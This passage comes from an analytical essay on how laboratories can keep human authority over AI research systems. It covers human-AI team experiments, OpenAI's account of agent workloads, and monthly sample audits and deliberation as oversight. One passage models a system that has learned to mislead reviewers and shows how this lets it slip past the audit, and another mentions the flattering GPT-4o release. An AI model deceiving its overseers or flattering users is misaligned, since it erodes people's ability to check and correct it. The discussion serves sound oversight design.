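| Choosing between fixed options | The better of people or AI alone | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | The better of people or AI alone | +0.19 |

The result for creating content is not clearly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

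In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also judge better when to trust the AI. The bird result shows a limit of the worked off-switch example. The person in that example decides without using the system's estimate, but people who see the estimate can sometimes do better than either they or the system could alone.

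The loss of 0.23 may be slightly too large, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever was higher by luck. The experiments also used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. They could compare people with AI only because each task had a measure of performance, such as whether a review was really fake. The results are therefore relevant to predicting which research ideas will work, but they are not evidence for letting a system overrule people about which ideas matter.

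### Dividing the authority

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company divides work between researchers and coding agents. It states, "People still set our research priorities", and adds that people also judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. This is the company's description of its own practice, and Fortune (2026) attributes the quoted statement to OpenAI without independent evidence.

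The small share of text devoted to planning is a poor measure of the agents' influence, because ranking 20 ideas takes few words but can determine months of work. OpenAI reports that by mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking that work would have about five minutes for each hour of it. Researchers could keep the formal right to decide while depending more and more on the agents' accounts of what happened. People also had the final say on releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o, and they relied on favourable test results.

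People could decide what matters, while AI systems predict what will work. Gabriel describes a similar proposal, in which people choose an AI system's fundamental goals and may delegate the detailed rules for achieving them. The three steps described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest how this could work for research ideas. A system could estimate each idea's novelty and chance of success separately, and people would decide how much each factor should count.

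Even a system that only gives advice can determine the result. In the earlier example, an ambitious idea with a 10% chance of success had an expected value of 2, against 0.8 for a modest one. If the system wrongly estimates that chance at 3%, the ambitious idea's expected value falls to 0.6 and the modest idea looks better, although people's view of what matters hasn't changed. People would be slow to discover this error from results, because ten such ideas would all fail 35% of the time if the true chance were 10%, and 74% of the time if it were 3%. People therefore need the power to pursue an idea against the system's forecast, as well as to say how important it is.

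Regular human labels would let people keep control of the standard without deciding every case. Each month, a laboratory could ask people to judge a random sample of the acts the system had approved, including some where it was highly confident. This could work even if people make too many mistakes to be relied on in single cases. People who err 10% of the time would approve 86% of the sample if 95% of the acts were good, but only 58% if 60% were good, and a sample of 100 would be enough to show the difference clearly.

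The check becomes much weaker if the system has learned to mislead people. Suppose 60% of the acts are good and people still approve 90% of those. Suppose they also approve 65% of the bad ones, which is about the rate at which misled readers accepted wrong answers on QuALITY. They would then approve 80% of the sample. The standard error for a sample of 100 is four points, so the check could easily miss the difference between this and the expected 86%.

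Deliberation before rating might help people notice such errors. Reviewers could record a first verdict before seeing the system's score, then examine the evidence, discuss the case and judge it again. If their verdict changed, their reasons could indicate whether they had learned something or just deferred. Discussion doesn't guarantee better judgements, since the paired conversations between safety researchers produced at most a modest rise in agreement. It also can't correct a bias that the whole group shares, such as scientists' preference for ideas like their own, so some reviewers should come from outside it.

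A half-hour discussion between two reviewers takes an hour of their combined time, enough for 20 quick ratings at three minutes each. A laboratory might therefore reserve discussion for setting standards, settling disputes and checking a small sample of decisions.

A laboratory could also reduce human review as evidence of a system's reliability accumulates, but that evidence should come from outcomes, not from the system's own confidence. If people err 10% of the time and the stakes are equal, the system should act alone only if more than 90% of the acts it chooses turn out well. A record of 95 successes in 100 would barely be enough, because the true rate could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%. The laboratory would have to repeat the test after any substantial retraining. It cannot build such a record for questions that only human valuation can settle, however well the system has predicted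 people's answers.
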